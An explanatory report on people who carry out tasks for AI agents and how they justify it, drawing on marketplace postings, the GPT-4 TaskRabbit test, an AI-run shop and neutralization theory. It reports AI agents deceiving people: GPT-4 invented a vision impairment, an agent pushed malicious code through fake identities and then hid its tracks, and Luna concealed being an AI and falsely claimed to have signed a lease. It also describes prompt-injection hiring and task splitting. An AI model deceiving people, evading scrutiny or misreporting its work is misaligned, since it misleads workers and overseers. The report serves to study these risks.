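# People who carry out tasks for AI systems, and how they justify it

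## What does it mean for a person to act for an AI system?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as web browsers, messaging accounts and payment services. It cannot stand on a street corner, sign for a parcel or show a passport at a bank, but it can pay a person to do these things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent can buy a person's physical presence, their access to services that require a real identity, or their influence over other people.

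A *recruit* is a person who carries out a task that an AI system has requested or directed, whether or not the person knows an AI system is involved. Many of these tasks are harmless errands. Others contribute to fraud, break-ins or sabotage, which raises the question of how ordinary people come to accept them. Because the practice is new and there is little direct evidence, much of what researchers know comes from people who did questionable work for other people.

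### Recruit, requester and principal

The *requester* is the person, AI agent or automated script that gives the recruit the task. The *principal* is the party whose goal the task serves. They are sometimes the same, as when a shopkeeper writes to a courier directly, but often they are different and the recruit deals only with the requester.

"Principal" is a term from economics. Jensen and Meckling (1976), whose account *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI, described an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide. If the two differ in their interests or their information, the principal pays for it, partly in the cost of monitoring and partly in decisions that the principal would not have made. A recruit stands at the end of two such delegations. Krook (2026), in *The AI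 Criminal Mastermind*, draws the arrangement as a pyramid, with a human user at the top, AI agents in the middle and human "taskers" at the bottom. Something can go astray at either step. (Criminal lawyers use the word differently. For them a principal is the person who commits the offence, which may well be the recruit.)

An ordinary user of an AI system is not a recruit, because the user gives the AI its task and the work serves the user's own goal. The distinction is a little less clear in practice because AI agents constantly ask their users for things, such as a missing password, approval for a payment, or a decision between two conflicting rules. A user who answers is still pursuing their own goal, unless an intruder has taken control of the agent and the user's approval serves the intruder instead.

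A person who talks to an AI agent becomes a recruit only by taking on a task for it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) deals with AI agents that contact other people on behalf of a principal, for instance to book a restaurant table or make a sales call. The people they contact have their own interests and may bargain hard for them.

Finally, a person who only loses by a scheme is a victim, not a recruit. Someone who sends their savings to a swindler is a victim. Someone who lets the swindler's takings pass through their bank account is a money mule, and is also a recruit if an AI system gave the instructions. A person can be both victim and recruit. The Irish Times' *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers* (2025) reports that in March 2025, two boys aged 15 and 17 were carrying out a bombing for Russian handlers at a railway station when the device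 in one boy's bag went off early, killing one of them. The handlers had allegedly triggered it remotely. They were human, but someone who acts for an AI system can also be both.

### Three questions that sort the cases

Recruits often have no way to find out whether the requester is an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job postings from a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Of these, 300 were labelled "human", including all 99 that were submitted through software channels instead of the website. People can run scripts too, so a software channel does not prove that an AI agent wrote the posting. Either way, the label does not help a worker tell who is hiring them. Someone may also think an AI wrote a message that a person typed.

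The psychological effects of working for an AI depend on whether the person believes they are doing so. Someone can't feel less guilty on the grounds that "it's only a machine" unless they think it is one. Findings about how people treat an AI therefore do not automatically apply to recruits who believe they are working for a human.

A recruit is *witting* if they know the purpose the task serves and *unwitting* if they do not. The distinction is an old one in intelligence work. The *CI Glossary* (2014), a compilation for American counterintelligence staff, defines a witting person as someone who is aware of a fact and also of its connection to intelligence activities. Both kinds of recruit know what they did, so the distinction depends on whether they know the task's purpose.

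In practice, knowledge comes in degrees. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), distinguishes mules who have no idea of the scheme, mules who ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind, and mules who are fully complicit. It uses "witting" only for the middle group, who suspect and carry on, perhaps after their bank has warned them, and says they generally started out unwitting. What a recruit knows or suspects can therefore change from one task to the next, and a single label for the whole episode may hide the moment at which they could have stopped. Krook expects that some people who work for AI agents will likewise suspect a crime and deliberately not ask.

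The goal of a task may come from a lawful owner who wants something ordinary done, or from a criminal operator who uses the AI agent as a convenient go-between. The AI agent may also depart from its instructions, in which case the task serves a goal that no human chose, and the AI agent takes the principal's place. Krook gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later learns that it has set up a pyramid scheme and hired people to run the physical side.

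Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of criminal operators on the marketplace, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting beyond what their owners had approved. They also describe a mixed case, which they did not observe, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a lawful owner's AI agent reads, and the agent then hires people for the attacker. The owner is innocent, and the principal is a criminal unknown to both the owner and the recruit.

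There is now at least one well-documented case of an AI agent trying to enlist a person without any human having asked it to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, but had they agreed, they would have been an unpaid and unwitting recruit. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse, and it cannot yet say to what extent the agent took the situation to be a fictional test. The incident shows that an AI agent can try to recruit someone unprompted,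 but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### A photograph for $25

Suppose an app offers someone $25 to go to an office building on a weekday morning, photograph the main entrance and upload the picture. The price is realistic, since $25 was the median payment per worker in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample.

The offer may come from a property-data company whose AI agent is doing market research on which buildings have step-free access. It may instead come from a burglar who wants to see the doors and cameras, and has told an AI agent to gather pictures of several buildings. Or it may come from a company that asked its AI agent to recover an unpaid debt from one of the tenants. The company expected the agent to send stern letters. Instead, the agent came up with a plan that no human wrote and the company would have forbidden. It needs to find out what the entrance looks like so that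 somebody can talk their way into the tenant's office and remove documents.

The recruit sees the same offer, does the same work and uploads the same file in each case. If the app states that an AI agent placed the order, the recruit can answer only the first of the three questions, about what the requester is. The property company can state its purpose truthfully, but the burglar can give the same explanation word for word. The debt-collecting AI agent could give a true but incomplete reason, such as "a client needs this for a file". To find out where the goal came from, the recruit would have to see the owner's instructions and compare them with what the AI agent went on to do.

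A recruit who learns of the burglary and takes the picture anyway goes from unwitting to witting, even though the task is the same.

Human requesters have already used errands much like this one, where neither the workers nor bystanders could tell the purpose from the task. Premise, a company in San Francisco, ran an app that paid people in dozens of countries small sums for tasks such as photographing banks and religious sites. Gizmodo, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that the company had done work for the US military and had told an American special operations task force in 2019 that it could design the jobs to "safeguard true intent". Premise replied that such operations were purely hypothetical. IAPP's *Data collection through mobile phone app raising safety concerns* reports that gig workers in Ukraine were accused of scouting targets for Russian strikes when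 they were photographing certain places for a research project with US Defense Department funding.

The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain minors in Kharkiv* describes two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds who received coordinates under the rules of a "quest game", went to each place, took photos and videos, and sent them to a Russian handler. According to the service, Russian forces used the material for air strikes on the city. The service told the press that two of the teenagers had believed they were playing for a cash prize. That may be true of the photography, but investigators also found an assignment to burn transformers on which troop movements to the front depended, and that is harder to mistake for a game.

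### How task splitting hides the difference

*Task splitting* means dividing a harmful plan into parts that each look harmless to the person doing them. The photograph is one such part. A second recruit might ring the building to ask when reception closes, and a third might hire a van. Each errand is legal and unremarkable. Krook analyses a far graver example, a terrorist attack split into five lawful purchases and enquiries, and concludes that a person who had only one of them would know nothing of the attack.

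Human planners do this as well; the two groups in Kharkiv, for example, operated separately. A human planner knows the whole plan, but if an AI agent has departed from its instructions, possibly nobody does. The recruits see only their own parts, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that, with AI agents in general, the owner sees outcomes but not the actions and reasoning that produced them. Unless somebody keeps and reads the agent's records, the plan is hidden from both the owner and the recruits.

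Splitting is harder to spot because honest firms do it too. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) concerns Appen, a company that hires people around the world to prepare data for AI systems and that held $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020. One worker, a Somali refugee in Kenya, transcribed two-minute recordings in no particular order for a project manager whose name the platform concealed. He and his friends used to ask one another what the work was about, but they never found out. The reporters could not establish whether those recordings had anything to do with the military. Small tasks without a stated purpose are normal in this kind of work, so a recruit who receives one has little reason to be alarmed.

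### Why excuses matter for security

A *rationalization* is a reason that a person gives, to themselves or to others, that makes a doubtful act seem acceptable. It can come before the act or after it. The photographer might think that anyone can photograph a public street, that the app must have checked its customers, or that somebody else would take the $25 anyway. Some of these thoughts may be true. What makes them rationalizations is the job they do, which is to close a question that the person would otherwise have to look into. (Psychologists and criminologists disagree about how this works and whether the excuse really comes first.)

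This matters for security because a plan that needs people can fail at each person. The maintainer in the AISI incident reviewed the code and refused to approve it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for dangerous files. AISI observed that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. There is some evidence from Ukraine that people also stop plans by human recruiters. Babel's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation* cites the juvenile police, who said that about 50 minors had reported attempts to bribe them over messaging apps. Nobody knows how many others received such messages and didn't report them, so this figure can't be used to calculate a refusal rate.

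A ready excuse removes this check for some people. Someone who suspects nothing doesn't need an excuse, and someone who is happy to help with a burglary hardly needs one either. Excuses matter most for people who have noticed that something is wrong and are reluctant to take part. Splitting up a task reduces the number of people who become suspicious, and rationalization helps those who do to go ahead anyway.

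Refusing also has limits, because another worker can take the photograph the next day. When people publicly challenged its code, the AI agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A recruit who refuses without telling anyone may only delay the plan by a day. If the recruit also warns the platform, the building's staff or the police, someone has a chance to find the other parts of the plan.

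### What kinds of evidence exist

The most direct evidence is records of AI agents making requests of real people, mostly marketplace postings and incident reports. These records show what the agents asked for and sometimes whether anyone complied, but they contain almost nothing about what the recruits were thinking.

In some experiments, researchers give volunteers an adviser or supervisor that is an AI, or that the volunteers believe is one, and measure whether they cheat or obey. This allows a clean comparison with a human requester, but the stakes are usually small, and the volunteers know they are in a study, where someone has presumably ruled out serious harm.

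The largest body of evidence concerns human requesters. It covers gig workers, money mules, insiders (people who turn their authorised access against their own organisation) and the untrained people whom intelligence services hire for one or two cheap, deniable acts. These cases involve real money, harm and prison sentences, but the accounts come largely from people who were caught and have good reason to claim ignorance. Any claim that they would have behaved the same way if an AI had given the instructions is an inference, and it is stronger for some parts of the process than for others. A small payment probably works in much the same way whoever sends it, but loyalty to a handler, or fear of one, may not carry over to an AI.

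Legal and theoretical work such as Krook's establishes what could happen and who would be responsible, but it does not show how many people would agree to act for an AI system.

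## Who carries out tasks for AI systems today, and who is behind the requests?

People known to have worked for an AI system include an odd-job worker in a safety test, applicants on a marketplace that opened in 2026, and the staff of a shop and a café that a startup runs as experiments. The cases differ a lot in how much the AI did by itself and how easy it is to find out who wanted the work done.

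### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case comes from a test of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. One of ARC's tasks involved TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, reports that the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

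The testers had the idea of hiring somebody, though a reader of that summary could easily think GPT-4 did. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that they told the model to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, the fake name Mary Brown, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The testers had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for the model and described the pages to it in text.

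The researcher stepped in more directly once. After the worker had opened the account, the login page showed another CAPTCHA, and the model proposed handing it to a second copy of itself. The researcher deleted the proposal and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model continued from there.

GPT-4 did the rest. It wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from a list, answered the worker's questions and came up with the excuse about its eyesight. The published part of its instructions contains no order to deny being a robot, although the false name had already set it up to pass as a person.

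The worker solved one CAPTCHA, then asked about robots, half in jest and with a laughing reaction. The worker sent the second solution within about five minutes of the question. The transcript doesn't show whether the worker believed the excuse or was just content to have an answer. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but by then the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

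OpenAI described the examples in its document as "cherry picked" and reported that ARC had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. ARC's test showed that GPT-4 could hold a conversation with a hired worker and deceive them if people set up the accounts and operated the browser. AI agents in 2026 need much less of that help.

### A marketplace built for AI agents

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. A customer posts a task with the place, the price and the proof required, such as a photograph. People apply, and the customer or the customer's AI agent chooses one. The site holds the payment in escrow until the customer has checked the proof and approved the work.

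People can do all this on the website, and software can do it through an API (a set of commands by which one program operates another) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. An AI agent with an MCP connection can hire someone by using a tool, just as it would to search the web or send an email.

According to Mehta and Deshkumar, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers and 4.8 million visits within two weeks of its launch. In early December 2026, its homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. If both figures count the same thing, about two-thirds of those people signed up in the first two weeks, when the press was covering the launch. A profile shows only that somebody registered, and the homepage doesn't list how many jobs have been completed or how many people have been paid.

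Most of the site's suggested uses are ordinary. A customer can hire someone to inspect a shopfront, collect a package, document an event, hold a sign on a busy corner, compare designs or take part in user tests. The site also serves human customers, who could want any of these.

### What the postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, which were all from the previous two weeks. The two researchers separately marked whether each posting was relevant to security. They discussed the 24 postings they disagreed about and counted any they could not settle as harmless. They then sorted the relevant postings into six types of abuse.

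| Type of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier with location data attached |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 workers |
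| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link and pass its identity check |

The six types add up to 35 postings, or roughly one in nine. This total is uncertain because the researchers counted 51 abusive postings when they tested seven simple screening rules on the same sample.

The median price of $25 per worker is for all postings, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each, although the paper's abstract gives it as the median for the abusive tasks. Most of the abusive work paid less, as the table shows. Posing as someone else paid far more, and the most detailed posting of that type offered $1,800 for 30 hours of work.

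Seven of the 12 reconnaissance postings in the table came from one automated system that paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The table includes them because the same method could be used to check when a guarded building is empty, but phoning a library harms nobody. Another posting is much harder to explain as harmless, because it asked for someone to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person, and it required skill in open-source investigation.

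In the account fraud group, one posting offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, which the paper describes as textbook recruitment of money mules. The account is in the name of the person who opens it, and the requester's name appears nowhere. Customers were buying abusive work on ordinary freelance sites long before AI agents existed, so the postings are not evidence that AI created the demand for it.

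Some of the doubtful postings drew many more applications than the sample's median of 29. One request for Gmail accounts drew 87, the request for help with passcodes drew 79, and a posting from the same source as the interview impersonation drew 72. A demand for "discretion and confidentiality" evidently did not deter everyone. However, the authors picked these examples because they were interesting, and a second request for Gmail accounts drew only eight applications. Higher pay partly explains the appeal in some cases. It is also unclear how many applicants read the description closely or would have done the job.

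### Few applicants got work

The 303 postings offered 12,049 places, since a single posting can ask for hundreds of workers. Customers appear to have filled 295 of those places, or 2.4%. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 postings, or 97.4%, had at least some of their places filled, but this can't be right, because their own breakdown lists 168 postings as still open and another 50 as cancelled. In their next sentence, they treat 295 as the number of filled places, which is consistent with the breakdown.

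Even this is uncertain, because a table in the same paper gives the rate as 0.8%. The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. With 295 places filled, that is about 173 or 102 applications for each one. Either way, the site had far more people looking for work than it had places filled.

Nine postings, mostly campaigns for social media engagement, account for 194 of the 295 filled places. So the typical person who got work through the site in its first two weeks was probably following an account for about a dollar, not photographing buildings or carrying parcels. More than nine in ten postings allowed people to work remotely, even though the business sells physical presence.

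Doing the work did not guarantee payment, either. One of the paper's authors applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application and paid nothing. Escrow did not help, because the customer got the follow before owing any payment.

The paper suggests that this is common, since 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" had no filled places. That may be right, but a customer who lost interest and closed the posting would leave the same record. One unpaid follow is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

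The study documents tens of thousands of applications, some of them for plainly dubious jobs. It includes no interviews with workers, so it cannot show what the applicants told themselves about the work or about who was offering it.

### Was an AI behind the postings?

Of the 99 postings from software channels, 47 came through MCP and 52 through the API. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs that nobody had typed them by hand. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of which was "Claude". The library postings told workers to send results to an address that, on any computer, refers to that same computer. A human customer would have no use for such an instruction, but a program that had pasted in its own settings might well produce it.

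This is good evidence of automation, though a person could have written both the jobs and the script that posted them. The sample is also narrow, because the 99 postings came from only 28 accounts, and the five busiest posted 49 of them.

Several of the postings that sound most like the work of an AI agent also sound like stunts. An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to wait at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The paper describes the technical detail and rapid posting as consistent with an AI writing on its own, but someone having fun with a new website could also have produced both.

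A third account used the marketplace to sell software for automating it. Launch week accounted for 57% of all postings, and the share of postings made through software channels later fell to about a quarter. Much of the early activity may therefore have been people trying out something new.

A less showy but more persuasive case is an account that used the names "Cursor Agent" and "User" to post seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside Cursor, a program in which AI helps people write code. It is easy to imagine an AI coding assistant getting stuck and paying a stranger to do part of the job. The paper raises the possibility that the developer did not know about the posts, but it could not rule out that a person wrote them.

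The figure of 99 could also be too low, because an AI agent that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor in the site's records. But the most detailed requests for Gmail accounts and for an interview impersonator came through the website, and nothing about them suggests that an AI was behind them. Most likely, human fraudsters had noticed a new place to find cheap labour. The site labelled nearly every requester "human" regardless of channel, so applicants could not tell whether a request came from a person or an AI.

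### The shop that Luna manages

A shop in San Francisco is a clearer case, because its owners say openly that an AI agent runs it. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, opened Andon Market in April 2026. The agent, called Luna, at first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company asked Luna to set up a profitable shop and gave it an internet connection, a company card and a budget of $100,000. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

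The fullest description is in *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an April NBC News report. Luna, the AI in charge of the store, chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and designed the logo. It also wrote a job advertisement, posted it on the job site Indeed, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and hired two.

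Luna also gave orders to its owners' staff. It booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and told Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, to be there. It noticed in security camera images that a shop worker was using a phone during a quiet hour, and it tightened the rules in the staff handbook.

People on the Andon Labs team still signed the lease, opened the bank and email accounts, gave Luna its first instructions and continued to approve large purchases. Luna told NBC News that it had signed the lease, which Stamm said was untrue. An AI agent's description of its work is therefore poor evidence of who did what, and the same caution applies to Luna's claim that the job drew more than 100 applications.

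Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs legally employs the shop workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. They are therefore much better protected than someone who answers an anonymous posting, and they can turn to a human employer if Luna fails or gives an absurd order.

### How the dismissal came about

In August 2026, TIME published the exclusive *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The headline is partly accurate. The worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but, as Stan explains, had since lost track of it. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action.

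Andon Labs then intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), Luna had advised giving the worker the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it. That person was in a sense also acting for Luna, though they had the authority to refuse.

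After its owners raised the question, the AI made a recommendation, and the owners put it into effect. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner.

Andon Labs has an interest in the more dramatic version of the firing. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to market the startup. Andon Labs announced the event as possibly the first time an AI boss had fired a human. But it also disclosed that Luna had needed a nudge, which weakens the story and is a reason to trust the company's account of the sequence of events. The experiment continues, and by December 2026, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered the shop, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. Its lapses in the spring and summer may therefore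 be a poor guide to how it manages people now.

### What the workers said about taking the job

Luna's policy was to tell applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When a member of the Andon Labs team asked why, it replied that the information would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. This is milder than GPT-4's lie about having a vision problem, but applicants still had to become suspicious before they would ask.

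Felix Johnson, one of the two people hired, told NBC News that he had been "a bit wary" before applying because he knew Indeed for its AI scams. The interview impressed and slightly jarred him. He knew that an AI was watching him at work but found it "not that bad, at least not yet", and said that the world had not reached the stage of the *Terminator* films. As he saw it, Luna was only running a shop, and he had plenty of experience helping to manage shops.

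An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires in August called the job the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal did not unsettle him, because he thought the colleague was unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that the shop was not making money.

The painter of the shop's mural had a much worse experience. Luna found the painter through Yelp and sent them a design of a smiling moon. The painter, who avoids using AI and opposes it on environmental grounds, didn't know at first that the customer was an AI. NBC News Clone quotes the painter as saying that the whole thing "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna. They called the situation demoralizing and asked for anonymity because they feared Luna might retaliate. They still finished the mural. "I am just a worker trying to do a job," they wrote.

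The painter is the most interesting of the three for understanding how people come to do things they object to, because Johnson and his colleague had no strong objection to overcome. The painter had one, but after learning the truth partway through, finished the work anyway and explained the decision in terms of a tradesperson's role rather than who the customer was. We should not make too much of this, since painting a smiling face on a wall does no harm, and leaving a commission half finished loses a painter money and damages their reputation. Nobody in the shop was asked to break a law or hurt anyone, so their remarks explain why people accept an AI as a boss, but not why they might commit a crime if it told them to.

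### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an AI agent called Mona is in charge. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help.

The staff there questioned some of Mona's decisions. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame".

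These workers could see the whole task and knew more about kitchens than Mona did. Someone who receives one small errand from an unknown requester has neither advantage. The staff also risked little by objecting to an order for eggs, so we cannot infer from this episode what they would do if an instruction were plausible but wrong.

### Who asked, who knew and whose goal it was

The previous section sorted cases by what the requester is, whether the recruit knows the purpose, and where the goal comes from. We know much more about these points in some of the cases below than in others.

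| Case | Was the requester an AI? | Did the recruit know the purpose? | Whose goal was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | Yes, with a researcher working the browser; the worker asked and got a false answer | Knew what the account was for, but not that it was part of a test | ARC's researchers |
| Marketplace postings in Mehta and Deshkumar | Usually impossible to tell | Fairly obvious in the impersonation job, hidden in the phone calls | Fraudsters in some cases, unknown in most |
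| Shop staff in San Francisco | Yes, and they knew it once hired | Yes | Andon Labs |
| The mural painter | Yes, but the painter learned this only partway through | Not at first | Andon Labs |
| Café staff in Stockholm | Yes, and they knew it | Yes | Andon Labs |

We have complete answers only where an organisation staged the case and published what happened. Answers are mostly missing for the marketplace, where strangers hire strangers and harm is most likely. The gap is serious because a fraudster who uses an AI agent has every reason not to publish anything.

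In every staged case, the AI agent pursued a goal set by people. ARC wanted the 2Captcha account, and Andon Labs wanted a profitable shop. But the agents chose some of the means. GPT-4 and Luna each chose to keep a worker from learning that the worker was dealing with an AI, and nobody is known to have told them to. An AI agent can therefore mislead a recruit while pursuing its owner's lawful goal, without the owner intending it or knowing about it.

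## How do people justify tasks they would otherwise refuse?

The painter who worked for Luna disapproved of AI but finished the mural because they were a worker with a job to do. Someone with doubts about a crime could give the same reason for taking part. Criminologists and psychologists have collected such reasons since the mid-twentieth century from people who acted for themselves, their friends or human superiors, so applying their findings to people who work for an AI system is an inference.

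Suppose a stranger posts an offer of $40 to anyone who will open an account with a payment service in their own name, pass the identity check and send over the login details. The stranger doesn't explain what the account is for. RentAHuman carried offers much like this one in its first weeks. A student who is short of money hesitates, because they would not normally lend a stranger their identity, but they could justify accepting in many ways.

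### Five techniques of neutralization

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that many juvenile delinquents seemed to believe in the rules they broke. These delinquents felt guilty when caught, admired honest people and considered some victims off limits, such as their friends. Sykes and Matza therefore doubted the view, held by many sociologists in the 1950s, that juvenile crime came from a delinquent subculture whose values were the reverse of everyone else's.

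Most rules have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but most people make an exception for enemy soldiers in combat, and the criminal law accepts defences such as necessity and self-defence. In Sykes and Matza's explanation, delinquents stretch these exceptions to cases that neither the law nor society would accept. They called these stretched exceptions techniques of neutralization because they neutralize disapproval, including the person's own, before the act, so the person can break a rule and still believe in it.

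In *denial of responsibility*, the person blames the act on an accident or on forces outside their control. The student might think, "My rent is due on Friday and nobody else is hiring." In *denial of injury*, the person decides that nobody really gets hurt. The student might think, "It's an empty account, so who could it harm?"

*Denial of the victim* has two versions. In one, the person claims the victim deserves it, as in "Banks rip people off all the time." In the other, the victim is absent, unknown or abstract and hardly comes to mind. The student will never meet anyone who loses money through the account, so this version may not require conscious thought.

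*Condemnation of the condemners* shifts attention to the faults of whoever would object: "That company sells everyone's data, and it wants to lecture me about identity checks?" In an *appeal to higher loyalties*, the person puts the demands of a small group, such as friends or family, above those of society: "My sister needs this money." The student may still think the rule is good and see the choice as a painful dilemma.

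The techniques don't always work. Sykes and Matza noted that many delinquents still felt guilt and shame, and that some were so cut off from law-abiding society that they hardly needed an excuse.

They had teenagers in mind, but Kieffer and Sloan (2009) argue in *Overcoming Moral Hurdles* that the same five headings fit the excuses of white-collar offenders. Donald Cressey had already found in the early 1950s that embezzlers told themselves they had "only borrowed" the money.

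### Eight mechanisms of moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura gives a similar list in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He argues that people usually refrain from harmful acts because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards, but that this self-censure works only when something activates it. People can disengage it through eight mechanisms, which change how they see the act, their own part in it, its consequences or its victims.

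| Mechanism | What the person does | What the student might say | Closest technique in Sykes and Matza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Gives the act a worthy purpose | "Some people can't get an account any other way." | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a harmless name | "It's just verification work." | Denial of injury, in part |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "It's not as if I'm hacking anyone." | None |
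| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as someone else's decision | "What happens to the account is up to the customer." | Denial of responsibility |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Shares the blame among many people | "Hundreds of people are doing this." | Denial of responsibility |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | "They'll probably never even use it." | Denial of injury |
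| Dehumanization | Sees the people harmed as less than human | "They're just marks." | Denial of the victim |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victim or the circumstances | "Anyone who falls for a scam should have been more careful." | Denial of the victim |

The two lists largely overlap on responsibility, harm, victims and higher purposes. Bandura's list includes advantageous comparison, which is missing from Sykes and Matza's older list, but has no counterpart to their condemnation of the condemners. Sykes and Matza mention euphemisms only in passing, for example when a car thief talks about "borrowing". The higher loyalty they describe is usually to a gang or a friend, whereas Bandura's moral justification can appeal to a nation, a religion or world peace.

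Two of Bandura's observations fit paid errands particularly well. When an organisation divides work into small jobs that seem harmless, people stop thinking about whether the work is right and concentrate on doing their own part efficiently. He also observes that the most useful functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of what they do. The student might take pride in sending the login details promptly and earning a good rating, and never consider what the account is for.

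People can also avoid finding out how their work will be used. Bandura describes an American arms dealer, Terpil, who avoided learning how his customers would use their weapons and said, "I don't ever want to know that." The student can do the same by not asking the customer questions.

### How close is each excuse to an admission?

Later researchers added so many techniques that their lists began to overlap. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) sorted 1,251 different excuses from the academic and professional literature into four categories, 12 techniques and 60 subtechniques. They ordered these by how much room each leaves for another excuse if it fails.

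A person who starts by distorting the facts has the most other justifications to fall back on. The student can first say, "The account will stay empty." If the bank shows that money has passed through it, the student can stop disputing the facts and negate the norm: "Everybody bends those rules." Once the student accepts that the rule applied and that they broke it, they can still blame the circumstances: "I had no other way to pay the rent." The last category is hiding behind oneself: "I'm hopeless with money, and I wasn't thinking." A person who gives up that justification too can do little except admit guilt.

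Most of the older techniques fall into the first three categories. People distort the facts when they play down the harm or dehumanize the victim. They negate the norm when they use euphemisms, make favourable comparisons, attack their accusers or appeal to a higher purpose, and they blame the circumstances when they pass responsibility to a boss or a group. The fourth category adds excuses that are not explicit in either of the older lists, such as ignorance, exhaustion and weak will.

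Kaptein and van Helvoort's model ranks excuses by what the person using them admits, not by how true or convincing the excuse is. It places ignorance near the end because someone who says "I didn't know" has stopped denying that the act was wrong. But an unwitting recruit who says this may be telling the truth, and then it is a better answer than any of the earlier excuses.

Kaptein and van Helvoort tested the categories by asking nine academics and practitioners to sort 30 of the excuses. The panel chose the same subtechnique as the researchers in 85% of cases and the same broader technique in 93%. This is good evidence that different people can use the categories consistently. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the categories still needs testing, and they do not claim that everyone starts at the top and works down.

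### Why people need an excuse at all

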